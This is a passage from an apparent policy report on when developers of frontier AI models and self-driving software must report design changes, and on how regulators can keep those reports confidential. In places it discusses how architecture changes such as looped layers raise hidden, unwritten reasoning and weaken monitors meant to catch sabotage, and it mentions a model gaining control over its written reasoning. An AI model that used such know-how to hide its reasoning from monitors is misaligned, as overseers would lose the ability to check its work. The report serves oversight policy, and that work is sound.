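None of the three state laws defines "substantially modified", as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes for Illinois. Each law instead requires large developers to publish a risk management framework that explains how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough to report. Smaller developers don't have to publish a framework, so outsiders may never learn what test they use. In Illinois, even large developers don't have to publish one until 2028, a year after the duty to report substantial modifications takes effect, although most will already have published one for California.

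Kwon and Casper found the same problem in January 2026 in how these laws treat models that companies use only internally. In California and New York, a large developer must review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines the word, so it could refer to how long employees use the model, how many use it, or how much the company relies on the results. Both states also require a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, but they don't specify which changes to a model require an earlier update. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January and then fine-tunes daily through February. By March the model could be substantially more capable, even though no single change was large enough to report.

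Small updates can add up to a large change that is never reported. Suppose a company counts a change as substantial if it raises the model's score on a test of dangerous skills by more than 10%. Seven updates that each raise the score by 5% would together raise it by about 41% without triggering a report. Comparing each version with the last reported one would solve this problem, but none of the three laws requires it.

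There is a reasonable case for leaving the term open. A legislature defining a substantial modification in 2025 might have used the number of parameters, which would have missed looping. Companies also know their systems better than lawmakers do. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 review of SB 53 by the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, describes this approach as one in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check their claims (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). According to the review, California still has to make several basic choices about how to carry out the law, including how detailed the companies' frameworks should be. The level of detail matters here because a company can define a substantial modification in one vague sentence or with a list of specific changes.

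So far, disclosure relies much more on trust than on verification. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, and that enforcement therefore depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Kwon and Casper add that regulators receive summaries of the companies' assessments without the underlying data.

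The audits in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will help with part of this. The auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer, can see unredacted documents, and must report any material departure from the law's requirements on frameworks and transparency reports. An auditor could therefore find that a company had ignored its own test for substantial modifications. But if that test counted only changes that come with a new product name, a company that applied it faithfully might well pass the audit.

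### Approving planned changes to medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can settle in advance which changes to a medical device need a new review. Normally, the maker needs one for any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This was awkward for makers of AI software, who want to retrain it often. In 2022 Congress allowed them to submit a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device.

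According to FDA guidance from December 2024, a plan has three parts. The maker describes the specific changes it intends to make. It sets out a protocol for making them, covering the data, the retraining, the tests and the results the new version must achieve. It also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might interact. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make these changes without another submission, provided it follows the protocol and the new version passes the tests.

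Suppose a company sells software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. Under its plan, it may retrain the software on images from new scanners if the new version still finds at least 95% of the bleeds in a fixed set of test scans and raises no more false alarms than before. The company could retrain four times a year without asking the FDA. If it also wanted the software to read the patient's medical notes, which the plan didn't cover, the ordinary rule would apply and the company would probably need a new review.

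The main advantage is that the company and the regulator agree on which changes must be reported before the company has a finished product and a release date. The company also has a reason to describe its future changes precisely, since the regulator is unlikely to approve a vague plan. The EU's definition of a substantial modification similarly excludes changes that the provider planned in its first assessment.

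An architecture change is harder to plan this way than retraining. To list one, a maker would have to know the new design well enough for the FDA to judge it in advance. The promised tests would also have to stay informative after the change. For the brain-scan software they probably would, since they compare its answers with known diagnoses, regardless of how it reached them. For the modular car described earlier, a plan to repeat the perception module's tests would be useless once the developer had removed that module.

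The FDA's approach also relies on its power to keep a device off the market. A company that submits a plan gets permission to skip later reviews. A language model developer in the United States doesn't need approval, so it would gain nothing from a plan unless a legislature required approval or made ordinary reporting so burdensome that companies wanted to avoid it.

### Eight questions at nuclear plants

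American nuclear plants have worked for decades under a rule known by its number, 10 CFR 50.59. Each plant has a safety analysis report, which does much the same job as a safety case. When the operator wants to change something described in that report, it answers eight questions from the rule. Four ask whether the change would cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency or consequences of accidents, or in the likelihood or consequences of equipment malfunctions, that the report already analyses. The others ask whether the change would:

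- make possible a type of accident that the report doesn't analyse
- make possible a malfunction with a different result from those it analyses
- exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that contain radioactive material
- depart from a method of evaluation that the safety analysis relies on

If any answer is yes, the operator needs permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before making the change. If all the answers are no, it may go ahead, but it must keep a written evaluation that gives its reasons. At least every two years, it must also send the NRC brief descriptions of such changes, with summaries of the evaluations.

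The operator makes the first judgement, as with UN Regulation 156 for cars and the split between minor and major changes in aviation. But it has to answer the same specific questions each time, and the regulator eventually learns of the changes that didn't need permission as well as those that did. An inspector can challenge a written answer to "could this malfunction have a different result?" much more easily than a bare statement that a change was not substantial.

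The wording has still caused trouble. Until the NRC revised the rule in 1999, an operator needed permission if a change might increase the probability of an accident at all, and the agency and the industry disagreed about whether trivial increases counted. The new wording, "more than a minimal increase", solved that problem, but engineers then had to argue about what is minimal. Later, as plants replaced analogue controls with digital ones, they had to work out whether one software fault could disable several pieces of equipment that the old analysis treated as failing separately. The general question about malfunctions with a different result covered this danger, which a list of specific parts might have missed, although the NRC had to publish further guidance on it in 2018.

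Operators can also answer the questions wrongly. The San Onofre plant in California installed redesigned steam generators in 2010 and 2011, after its operator had concluded under the rule that the new generators themselves did not need the NRC's permission. A tube in one of them leaked in January 2012, within a year of that reactor's restart. Inspectors found unexpected wear on thousands of tubes, and the operator permanently closed the plant in 2013. The NRC's inspector general later found that the agency had missed an opportunity to question the operator's evaluation during a 2009 inspection. A full review might not have found the vibration that wore out the tubes, since the designers had missed it. But the case shows the risk of relying on a developer's answers without careful outside review.

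### Three changes under each rule

To compare these triggers, take three changes:

- **The switch:** A carmaker replaces its modular driving software with a newly trained end-to-end network.
- **The loops:** A developer takes its released language model, which has 60 layers, and makes it run the middle 40 four times. The extra training uses 5% of the original computation.
- **The fine-tune:** The same developer trains the original model a little further on customer-service conversations, using 0.1% of the original computation.

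The table shows how each rule's wording would apply if the rule covered both cars and language models, though no rule does in practice. The row for the one-third guideline covers the case where another company makes the change. The last two rows are possible triggers that no law uses yet. Opaque serial depth is the measure of hidden step-by-step computation discussed earlier.

| Trigger | The switch | The loops | The fine-tune | Main weakness |
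|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation | New entry, no notice | New entry at most, no notice | New entry at most, no notice | The regulator has to ask |
| EU "substantial modification" | Yes, if compliance is in doubt | Yes, if compliance is in doubt | Rarely | Skips changes the provider planned |
| EU one-third guideline | Probably | No | No | Misses cheap redesigns and catches long training runs |
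| EU Model Report update | Yes | Probably | Only if it weakens the justification | The developer judges |
| State laws | Probably | The developer's test decides | Probably not | The report can omit the design |
| FDA change plan | Yes, unless in the plan | Yes, unless in the plan | No, if in the plan and it passes | Can catch harmless changes outside the plan |
| 10 CFR 50.59 | Yes, because the method of evaluation changes | Yes, if the monitor could now miss more | No, but the developer records why | A wrong answer may go unnoticed |
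| Failed safety-case assumption | Yes | Yes, if the case assumes little hidden reasoning | Rarely | Misses unwritten assumptions |
| Doubled opaque serial depth | Probably, if the old hand-offs count as readable | Yes, because the layers per word rise from 60 to 180 | No | Misses changes in training |

Nearly every rule covers the switch, at least if someone applies it honestly, but the rules differ more on the looped model. A rule based on the amount of training misses it because looping needs little extra training. A rule that leaves the definition to the developer covers it only if the developer chose a suitable test. The state laws would be more likely to cover the looped version if the developer released it under a new name, since it might then count as a new model. But a name is a poor basis for a safety rule, because a developer can change it without changing the model.

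If the fine-tune also made the chain of thought illegible, rules based on architecture, computation or opaque serial depth would still not require the developer to report the change. The code of practice, the nuclear questions and the safety-case trigger could all require a report, because they depend on how a change affects the safety argument.

A rule can also be too broad. If developers had to report every architecture change, they would report many redesigns that leave the safety evidence intact. This would be a small burden if they only had to send a notice, but a much larger one if they had to wait for permission. The nuclear rule limits this burden by requiring permission for changes that fail any of its questions and only a later summary of the rest.

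### Reporting a failed assumption

The most direct trigger would require developers to report any change that may invalidate an assumption in their current safety case. This fits the purpose of the duty and applies equally to changes in architecture and training.

Much depends on the law's wording. One version would require a report when the developer has reason to think that an assumption is false. Another would require one when the developer's evidence for the assumption comes from a design it has since changed. When Boeing expanded MCAS on the 737 MAX, it thought its high-speed analysis covered the worst case, so under the first version it could sincerely have reported nothing. Under the second, it would have had to report that its analysis of failures covered only the old speed range.

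Astra is a similar case. OpenAI was confident that architecture had not caused the model's greater control over its written reasoning, which would be a good answer under the first version. Under the second, the company would have had to say which of its earlier monitoring results came from models without the new design, and which tests it had repeated. The European code's phrase "reasonable grounds to believe" is closer to the first version, while the nuclear question about methods of evaluation is closer to the second. The second is the better model for a duty meant to tell a regulator that old evidence no longer applies. It will produce more reports, but a developer that has already repeated the tests can say so in a paragraph.

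A reporting trigger based on the safety case depends on the quality of that case. A developer that writes down 200 assumptions will have to report more often than one that writes down ten, so developers have an incentive to be vague. A regulator could reduce this problem by listing a few assumptions that every safety case must address. For a driving system, the list might include which parts other than the learned driver can stop the car. For a language model, it might include how much reasoning the model can do without writing it down, and what the monitor can read. Developers could add other assumptions to their own cases.

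Unnoticed assumptions, such as Boeing's about the angle-of-attack sensor, are a harder problem. Set questions help here too, because they cover consequences as well as parts. An engineer going down a list of modified components probably won't think of the sensor, but might if they have to say whether a familiar failure could now have a different result.

Two competent engineers would often agree on whether a specific assumption still has evidence behind it, but much less often on whether a change was "substantial" or a justification "materially undermined". A law can therefore narrow this judgement but not remove it, and the developer will usually make it first.

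### Reporting a change in a measurement

A law could avoid most of that judgement by naming a quantity and a threshold, as existing law already does with 10²⁶ operations. Candidates include opaque serial depth, the share of sabotage attempts a monitor catches, and the length of problem a model can solve without written reasoning. For a car, the quantity might be how often the new software acts differently from the old version on the same recordings.

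Kwon and Casper describe a trade-off in their discussion of internal models. Rules based on what a system does can target the right risks, but regulators have to rely on the company to tell them what the system does. Mechanical thresholds are easier to verify but may cover too much or too little. For example, DiffusionGemma could have exceeded a limit on depth even though it apparently caused little loss of oversight.

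Test scores measure the danger more directly than depth does, but they are noisy. Suppose a developer must file a report if the share of sabotage attempts that its monitor catches falls by at least five percentage points. If the true catch rate is 90% for both the old and new models, and the developer tests each on 200 attempts, chance alone will produce an apparent fall of at least five points in about one comparison out of 20. With 2,000 attempts per model, such false alarms would almost disappear.

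If the true fall is exactly five points, even a larger test will measure a fall above the threshold only about half the time. A developer that may run the test three times and submit the most favourable result will then have to report only about one time in eight. The rule therefore has to specify the number of attempts, which run counts, and how hard the testers must try to make the model hide its reasoning. It also has to name the monitor, because switching to a better one could hide a decline in the model.

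A fixed number also becomes outdated as measurements improve. Legislators must vote again to change a number in a statute, while an agency with rulemaking power can revise it without new legislation. New York's regulator may already have enough power to require such a number from developers. California's law gives large developers more freedom, but a developer can still choose a number for its own framework and publish it.

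A threshold works best alongside the question about failed assumptions. The developer would file a report automatically if the number crossed the threshold, so a large, measurable change would be difficult to explain away. For example, a looped model whose depth tripled would trigger a report however harmless the developer thought it. For every other change, the developer would answer a short list of set questions and keep a record of its reasons. These questions would lead to a report on a fine-tune that ruined the chain of thought, even though the model's depth stayed the same.

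## Can a regulator keep a trade secret?

A developer that describes a new architecture to an agency in confidence keeps its trade secret only if the agency does not disclose it. Mandatory reporting would put many such descriptions into government files, so the case for mandatory reporting depends partly on how well agencies protect them.

### The American rules

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone, including a competitor, can ask a federal agency for its records. The law professor Margaret Kwoka found that businesses file most of the requests at several agencies, including the FDA. An agency can withhold records under Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and other commercial or financial information that is privileged or confidential (FOIA Wiki, *Exemption 4*). Courts define trade secrets narrowly under this exemption, so most disputes are about what counts as "confidential".

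For 45 years, an agency that wanted to withhold a company's information usually had to show that releasing it would probably hurt the company's competitive position or make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future. The Supreme Court dropped that test in June 2019, in a case that began when the Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, asked how much each shop received in food stamp payments. Under the new rule, as described in SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, information is confidential if its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A company can therefore meet most of the test by routinely keeping the information private.

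Harm still matters because of a separate change to the law in 2016. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press explains that an agency can now use an exemption only if it can reasonably foresee harm from disclosure. The main exception to this requirement is for information that another law forbids the agency to release.

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority, whereas FOIA's exemptions only allow an agency to withhold records. Offenders lose their jobs and can be imprisoned for up to a year. Courts have read the Act as covering at least as much as FOIA's Exemption 4, so an agency that may withhold a company's secret usually must withhold it. A company can't sue under the Act itself, but it can ask a judge to stop an unlawful release.

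### A Tesla filing and a reporter's request

In November 2025, Tesla answered NHTSA's questions about its late crash reports and asked the agency's chief counsel to keep marked pages secret "in perpetuity". In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla wrote that the pages revealed details of its software, how its cars transmit data, and how it investigates incidents. It warned that "nefarious actors" could use them to smear its brand. Citing the Argus Leader ruling, it claimed that NHTSA had given at least some assurance of privacy and had long treated such material as confidential.

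The Code of Federal Regulations' *Confidential Business Information* (2003), usually called Part 512, sets out how NHTSA handles a company's request for confidentiality. The company marks the passages it wants protected, explains why, and includes a certificate in which an official vouches for the claim. It also submits a public version. NHTSA's staff can read everything but keep the marked passages confidential until the chief counsel rules on the claim.

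A reporter might then ask for the filing. If the chief counsel accepts Tesla's confidentiality claim, the reporter gets the public version and can appeal, then sue. If the chief counsel rejects it, Tesla has time to ask for reconsideration and can go to court before NHTSA releases anything. A judge may read the disputed pages in private. If NHTSA follows its own procedure, it is unlikely to release them without warning Tesla.

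A successful claim still doesn't guarantee complete secrecy. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) allows NHTSA to share confidential material with other federal agencies and with contractors, who may not release it further, and to disclose it under a court order. Congressional committees can obtain it too. After warning the company, NHTSA's head can also publish information about a possible defect when safety requires it. An AI agency would probably want the same power, since it might have to explain to the public why a model was dangerous.

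Part 512 also protects some kinds of information by default, such as plans for a future car model, which are confidential only until the model goes on sale. A similar rule would suit a report on an unreleased language model, although a developer would object if the design remained valuable after launch.

### Tesla's crash reports

The Washington Post sued NHTSA in 2024 for details of crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance software. Tesla asked the judge to block the release. According to Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public*, Tesla argued that competitors could use the data to assess how well each version of the software worked.

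The judge mostly agreed. Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) reported in April that the judge found hardware and software versions and the written accounts of crashes confidential, because releasing them would cause competitive harm. The judge was not convinced that NHTSA had shown such harm for data on the conditions in which each system was designed to operate, so that part of the case remained unresolved.

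This result makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a redesign made Tesla's cars safer, because they would need crash figures sorted by software version. Tesla's competitors would find those figures useful because they, too, could see whether the redesign had worked.

In 2026, Tesla removed the redactions from all 17 of its robotaxi crash accounts. According to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*, Tesla had been the only operator of self-driving cars to redact every account in full, while Waymo and others described their crashes in detail. Many of the 17 crashes were other drivers' fault, such as one in which a truck hit a Tesla that had stopped at a stop sign. In two, a remote operator had taken over and driven the car into a fence or a barricade. None of this information seems useful to a competitor.

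Tesla has not extended the change to driver assistance. In September, Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* was still matching almost entirely redacted reports to news stories about fatal accidents. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on, for reasons Tesla redacted. NHTSA also asked Tesla 21 questions about the Cybercab, its two-seat robotaxi. The public version of Tesla's answers contained no information, according to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026).

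So NHTSA's main problem in recent years seems to be too much secrecy rather than too little. An older dispute shows how secrecy can delay the checking of a safety claim. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the agency announced that Tesla's crash rate had fallen once the company added Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Salon (2019) reports that a sceptical researcher had to sue to get the data behind the claim, and that NHTSA had a poor record of defending such cases. When he got the data, he found that most of the cars had incomplete mileage records. He calculated that the crash rate had risen by more than half among the cars with complete records. He won before the Argus Leader ruling, and would probably have found it harder to win afterwards.

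### When forced disclosure takes property

The US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without compensation, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health and safety data to get its pesticides approved, and it objected when Congress let the agency publish such data and use them in judging competitors' products. The Court asked what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted each set of data.

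| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law then promised | Was later disclosure a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No specific promise of secrecy | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | The EPA would not disclose data that the company had marked as trade secrets | It could be |
| From October 1978 | The EPA could publish safety data and, under set conditions, use them for rivals' applications | No |

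For the last group, Monsanto knew the terms and chose to apply for approval anyway. For the middle group, the government had made a promise and might have to pay for breaking it. Monsanto still couldn't stop the scheme, because it could claim compensation afterwards.

Under an AI disclosure law, a developer's claim to secrecy would depend partly on what the government had promised when the developer filed. Suppose a law requires developers to report architecture changes from next January, and says the government will publish a one-line summary of each report and keep the rest confidential. A developer that files in March has little claim to secrecy for the summary, but a strong one for everything else. If the government later decided to publish the full reports, it might have to compensate developers for those it had already received. A regulator therefore has good reason to decide at the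 start which parts will become public.

Courts have sometimes limited Monsanto's reasoning. In 2002, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand, even though the companies knew about the law and could have stopped selling there. In 2015, the Supreme Court said that selling raisins was not a special benefit the government could grant in exchange for giving up property, and distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides. A government defending an AI disclosure law would want to argue that a frontier model is more like a pesticide than like raisins.

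These cases concern information that reaches the public or competitors. If a developer files its design in confidence and the agency keeps it secret, the design remains a trade secret and keeps most of its value. A takings claim against a purely confidential filing would be much weaker.

### xAI's challenge to California

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data, with no exemption for trade secrets. The summaries must cover 12 topics, such as the data's sources, size and collection dates. Developers must publish them before each release and each substantial update, which the law defines as one that materially changes how the system works or performs. The law has applied since January 2026 and covers systems released since 2022.

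xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued three days before the law took effect. It argued that the law took its trade secrets, compelled it to speak in breach of the First Amendment, and was too vague. In March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains that he found the trade-secret claim too abstract. xAI had described how datasets might differ between companies, but hadn't alleged that its own were unique, unusually large or cleaned in a distinctive way.

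xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that the court had not published a decision by 28 November and that the duty to publish remains in effect. xAI told the appeals court that even a partial account of its sources could tip off competitors. One of the judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

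In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (2026), Julius Hattingh of LawAI doubts the property claim. He points out that a company can say that it filters its data without revealing a clever new method for it. Companies can more easily claim secrecy for specific working details than for a general description. He considers xAI's case stronger for systems released before the law existed, since a company can't now withdraw from a market it entered in 2022. A duty to report architecture changes could avoid this problem by covering only changes made after the law takes effect.

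The free-speech claim is the greater threat to such laws. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech, which governments can regulate more easily than other speech, but he still saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear an appeals ruling could undo other disclosure laws, even if xAI loses. Bernal distinguished laws that make companies speak directly to the public from laws that make them report to the government. A ruling against California might therefore make requirements to publish summaries much harder to defend, but leave requirements for confidential filings in place.

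### Redactions in California and confidentiality in Europe

California's SB 53 lets a developer redact its published safety framework and transparency reports where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Confidential filings to the state, such as incident reports, are exempt from California's public-records law.

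Under Part 512, NHTSA receives the full text and can reject a company's claim of confidentiality. Under SB 53, the developer redacts its own publications and doesn't routinely send the full text to anyone. The attorney general could demand the full text in an investigation, but would first need a reason to suspect that something was missing.

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act works more like Part 512. The authorities that enforce the Act must protect trade secrets, including source code, and have adequate cybersecurity. They may request only data that is strictly necessary for assessing risks and exercising their powers, and must delete it once they no longer need it. Deletion limits what a hacker can steal, but a court that wanted a design description years later would depend on the developer's copy.

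European secrecy rules also have exceptions. Anyone can request documents from EU institutions, which can withhold them to protect commercial interests unless an overriding public interest justifies release. Companies opposing release need specific arguments here too. In 2020, the EU's highest court let the European Medicines Agency release a report on a drug trial because the manufacturer hadn't shown concretely how publication would harm it.

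### How secrets get out

No one seems to have systematically counted the trade secrets that regulators have failed to protect, and some thefts may never be discovered. The known cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often this happens, but they do show how the risks differ.

Release under public-records law is the risk that companies can contest most easily. In 2022, Waymo sued to stop California's vehicle regulator from giving a records requester parts of Waymo's application for a driverless permit, and won. Mistakes are more worrying than adverse rulings, because a court can't undo a disclosure once a competitor has learned the secret. In 1982, the EPA accidentally released the formula for Roundup, Monsanto's best-selling weedkiller, in response to a FOIA request.

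**Leaks and misuse by staff.** Cheng Yi Liang, a chemist at the FDA, used confidential information about pending drug approvals to make more than $3 million on the stock market, and went to prison in 2012. He traded on advance knowledge of the agency's decisions, not on the drugs' formulas. An AI regulator's staff could similarly trade on knowing that a company's release was about to be delayed.

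For ordinary leaks, the added risk may be modest. Suppose 500 of a developer's employees know about a new architecture and the company tells ten officials. If each person is equally likely to leak it, the filing raises the risk by 2%. Employees have caused the best-known losses in this industry. A senior engineer took about 14,000 files from Google's self-driving project before starting a company that Uber bought. xAI accused OpenAI of obtaining its secrets through a departing engineer. However, a judge found that xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI induced him to steal them, according to the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

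Hackers could steal trade secrets from a regulator even if few officials had read them. In late 2020, hackers broke into the European Medicines Agency and took documents about Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine, some of which later appeared online. In 2016, others stole unpublished company announcements from the US Securities and Exchange Commission and traded on them. A regulator that held every leading developer's designs would be an attractive target for foreign governments, and one break-in could expose all of those designs. This is the strongest practical objection to detailed filings, and the way to answer it is to collect less information, since a promise of confidentiality doesn't stop hackers.

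**Officials who join competitors.** People who understand frontier models are scarce, so an AI agency would hire from the industry and lose staff back to it. A former official could remember that a rival's looped design worked without taking any documents. The Trade Secrets Act refers to federal officers and employees, and its coverage of people who have left is doubtful. Ordinary trade-secret law can still apply to them, but proving that someone used a remembered idea is difficult. American pesticide law explicitly makes it a crime for former officials to disclose protected data, and an AI law could do the same. There is little public evidence of officials taking secrets to competitors, but this kind of loss is also the least likely to leave evidence.

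NHTSA and the FAA have received detailed filings for decades, and no comparable loss of design secrets from either agency is well known. That is mildly reassuring, but foreign intelligence services have probably been less interested in a car's braking software than they would be in a frontier model's architecture.

### What the regulator needs to know

The 1978 pesticide law let the EPA publish safety data but generally not manufacturing processes. Information about architecture changes could be divided in a similar way, because a safety case often depends on less specific information than a competitor would need.

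| The regulator's question | An answer that may be enough | What a competitor would want |
|---|---|---|
| How much can the model work out between readable words? | Its opaque serial depth at the highest planned number of loops, as a multiple of a public model's | Which layers loop and how the developer made the training work |
| Which safety evidence came from the old design? | A list of the tests affected and those repeated | The experiments that led to the new design |
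| Can anything except the learned driver stop the car? | What the separate system is, which sensors it uses and whether it has changed | The structure and training data of the driving network |
| Did the redesign make crashes more common? | Crashes and miles for each software version | The same figures |

An agency that held only the middle column would lose much less in a break-in and have less to withhold from a reporter. A developer would also struggle to persuade a judge like Bernal that such general statements were trade secrets.

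Sometimes the general answer won't be enough. To judge whether a developer could easily make a looped model much deeper, an engineer may have to know how the developer trained the loops. With crash figures, the regulator and the competitor want the same numbers. If NHTSA also required companies to report the mileage for each software version in confidence, it could work out whether a redesign had made the cars more dangerous and still keep all the figures private.

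## Proposals for confidential disclosure and outside checks

A developer can give a regulator a short answer that keeps the design secret, such as a figure for opaque serial depth, but someone has to check that the answer is true. Recent proposals differ mainly in who would check it and how much of the company they would see.

### Redwood Research's six-monthly reports

Redwood Research published its proposal a week after Astra's release. Redwood wants companies to report the depth of all their general-purpose models that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. This includes prototypes that only the company's researchers use, partly because a company can abandon a hard-to-monitor design more easily at that stage. Each company would publish the depth of its deepest model in serious use, the depths of the models its staff use most, and how it calculated them.

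Companies would also say whether their AI agents share memories that people can't read or exchange internal numbers instead of text. A depth figure can miss these exchanges.

Redwood Research suggests another measurement that could supplement or replace depth. The developer would test how well a model performs without written reasoning and compare any gain with the gain in its overall ability. If a new method improved silent reasoning far more than the trend in earlier models would predict, that would be a warning, whether the method involved architecture or training. This makes the measurement especially useful for a model like Astra, where people dispute the cause.

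Outside experts would see the company's unredacted monitoring results, judge whether it had described them accurately, and run their own experiments. These reviews would happen about every six months, and possibly whenever a new design greatly increased depth. Each company would also publish a policy explaining which designs it considers risky, what evidence would change its view, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. The policy would include roughly how much computing power and staff the company devotes to risky designs. Competitors might find this more useful than the depth figure, because it shows where the company expects progress to come from.

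Under the plan, most of this information would be public, with redactions for intellectual property, and regulators would get no special access. Participation is voluntary, so a company with something to hide could decline. A participating company could still take a design from prototype to release between two reports, unless it had agreed to an extra review after a large increase in depth.

### What ARI would have companies tell Washington

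Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that criticised the lack of checks in California's SB 53, proposed a federal law in its 2026 paper *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. The law would cover developers that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. These developers would send the government a confidential report every quarter, and another within four business days of discovering a material change. ARI adapted this timetable from American securities law, under which public companies file quarterly accounts and report major events in between.

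These filings would cover the automation of AI research, not architecture. A developer would report, for example, how much of its computing power goes to research that AI systems do autonomously, and what share of the results a person examines. ARI singles out automation because it could speed up progress in every dangerous area and outpace the government's schedule for updating its standards. In *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on an ARI framework with the same focus in October. A developer that added loops to a model would not have to file anything unless the change also affected how the developer automates research.

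A regulator could perhaps extend the scheme to architecture, since Congress would set only broad categories of disclosure and leave the details to rulemaking. One category covers safety, evaluation and oversight, and a question about unwritten reasoning would fit there. ARI would penalise knowingly false statements but never penalise a truthful disclosure on its own, which partly addresses the worry that compulsory reporting would discourage companies from testing.

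ARI proposes much heavier checks than Redwood Research does. Government examiners would continuously inspect each developer's safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks, and other officials would test the models. Private assessors would join them only after the government certified that there were enough qualified ones. Developers would pay these assessors through a fund that the regulator runs, and no assessor could earn more than a set share of its revenue from any one developer. In an emergency, officials could halt a model's development or use for 72 hours, or for longer if they asked a court to extend the order.

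ARI concedes that the government probably couldn't continuously examine every developer and every type of risk. Secrecy is another weakness, because the public would see only an annual summary of the filings and some information about safety and oversight. If officials ignored a worrying report, few people outside the government would know. With only a handful of developers, it might also be hard to publish a useful summary without revealing which company it describes.

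### The companies' blueprints and the bills in Congress

OpenAI published a plan for a federal law in June 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) goes through it clause by clause. Under the plan, developers would publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, with redactions to protect security and trade secrets, and hire an auditor each year to check that they followed their frameworks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, would evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without waiting for the evaluation.

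Khan objects that the developer would decide what to redact, under categories "broad enough to absorb almost anything", and that the auditor wouldn't check whether the report was complete. She argues that the developer should also file an unredacted version with a regulator, and that someone should have the power to settle disputes over redactions. NHTSA's procedure for carmakers already works roughly this way. OpenAI also leaves open when a new version of a model would need another evaluation. If that depended only on capability scores, a developer could redesign a model, keep its scores about the same and avoid a second evaluation.

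Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a testing regime in which the government could block or reverse a release that failed. Khan likens it to the FAA's. But the FAA also reviews designs and changes to them. Officials who only tested finished models could miss a redesign that made their tests uninformative. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares these two companies' positions with those of Google, Meta and Microsoft, and finds a variety of proposals without clear rules.

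The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would give officials much more access to designs. The Department of Energy could demand a developer's code, training data, weights and architecture details, and a developer that refused to take part couldn't release its model. This would solve much of the verification problem, but it would also create a collection of secrets that foreign governments would want to steal. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports that a more recent Senate measure would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies.

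In August 2026, the federal government finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but had still not released it the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). ARI writes that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases based on unspecified criteria. Without published rules, outsiders can't tell whether officials ask about architecture.

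In the earlier comparison of reporting triggers, a hypothetical developer makes the middle 40 of a model's 60 layers run four times, so each word passes through 180 layers. The plans would treat this change very differently from one another.

| Plan | What outsiders would learn about the loops | When | Could anyone stop the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | The public sees the new depth and the monitoring evidence | At the next six-monthly report, or perhaps sooner | No |
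| ARI | Probably nothing, unless an examiner asks | During an examination | Yes, in an emergency |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Whatever the developer leaves in its public report | Around release | No |
| Anthropic's framework | Test results, which may or may not reflect the loops | Before release | Yes, if the model fails |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Officials can demand the architecture itself | Before release | Yes, if the developer refuses to take part |

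### Assessors inside the company

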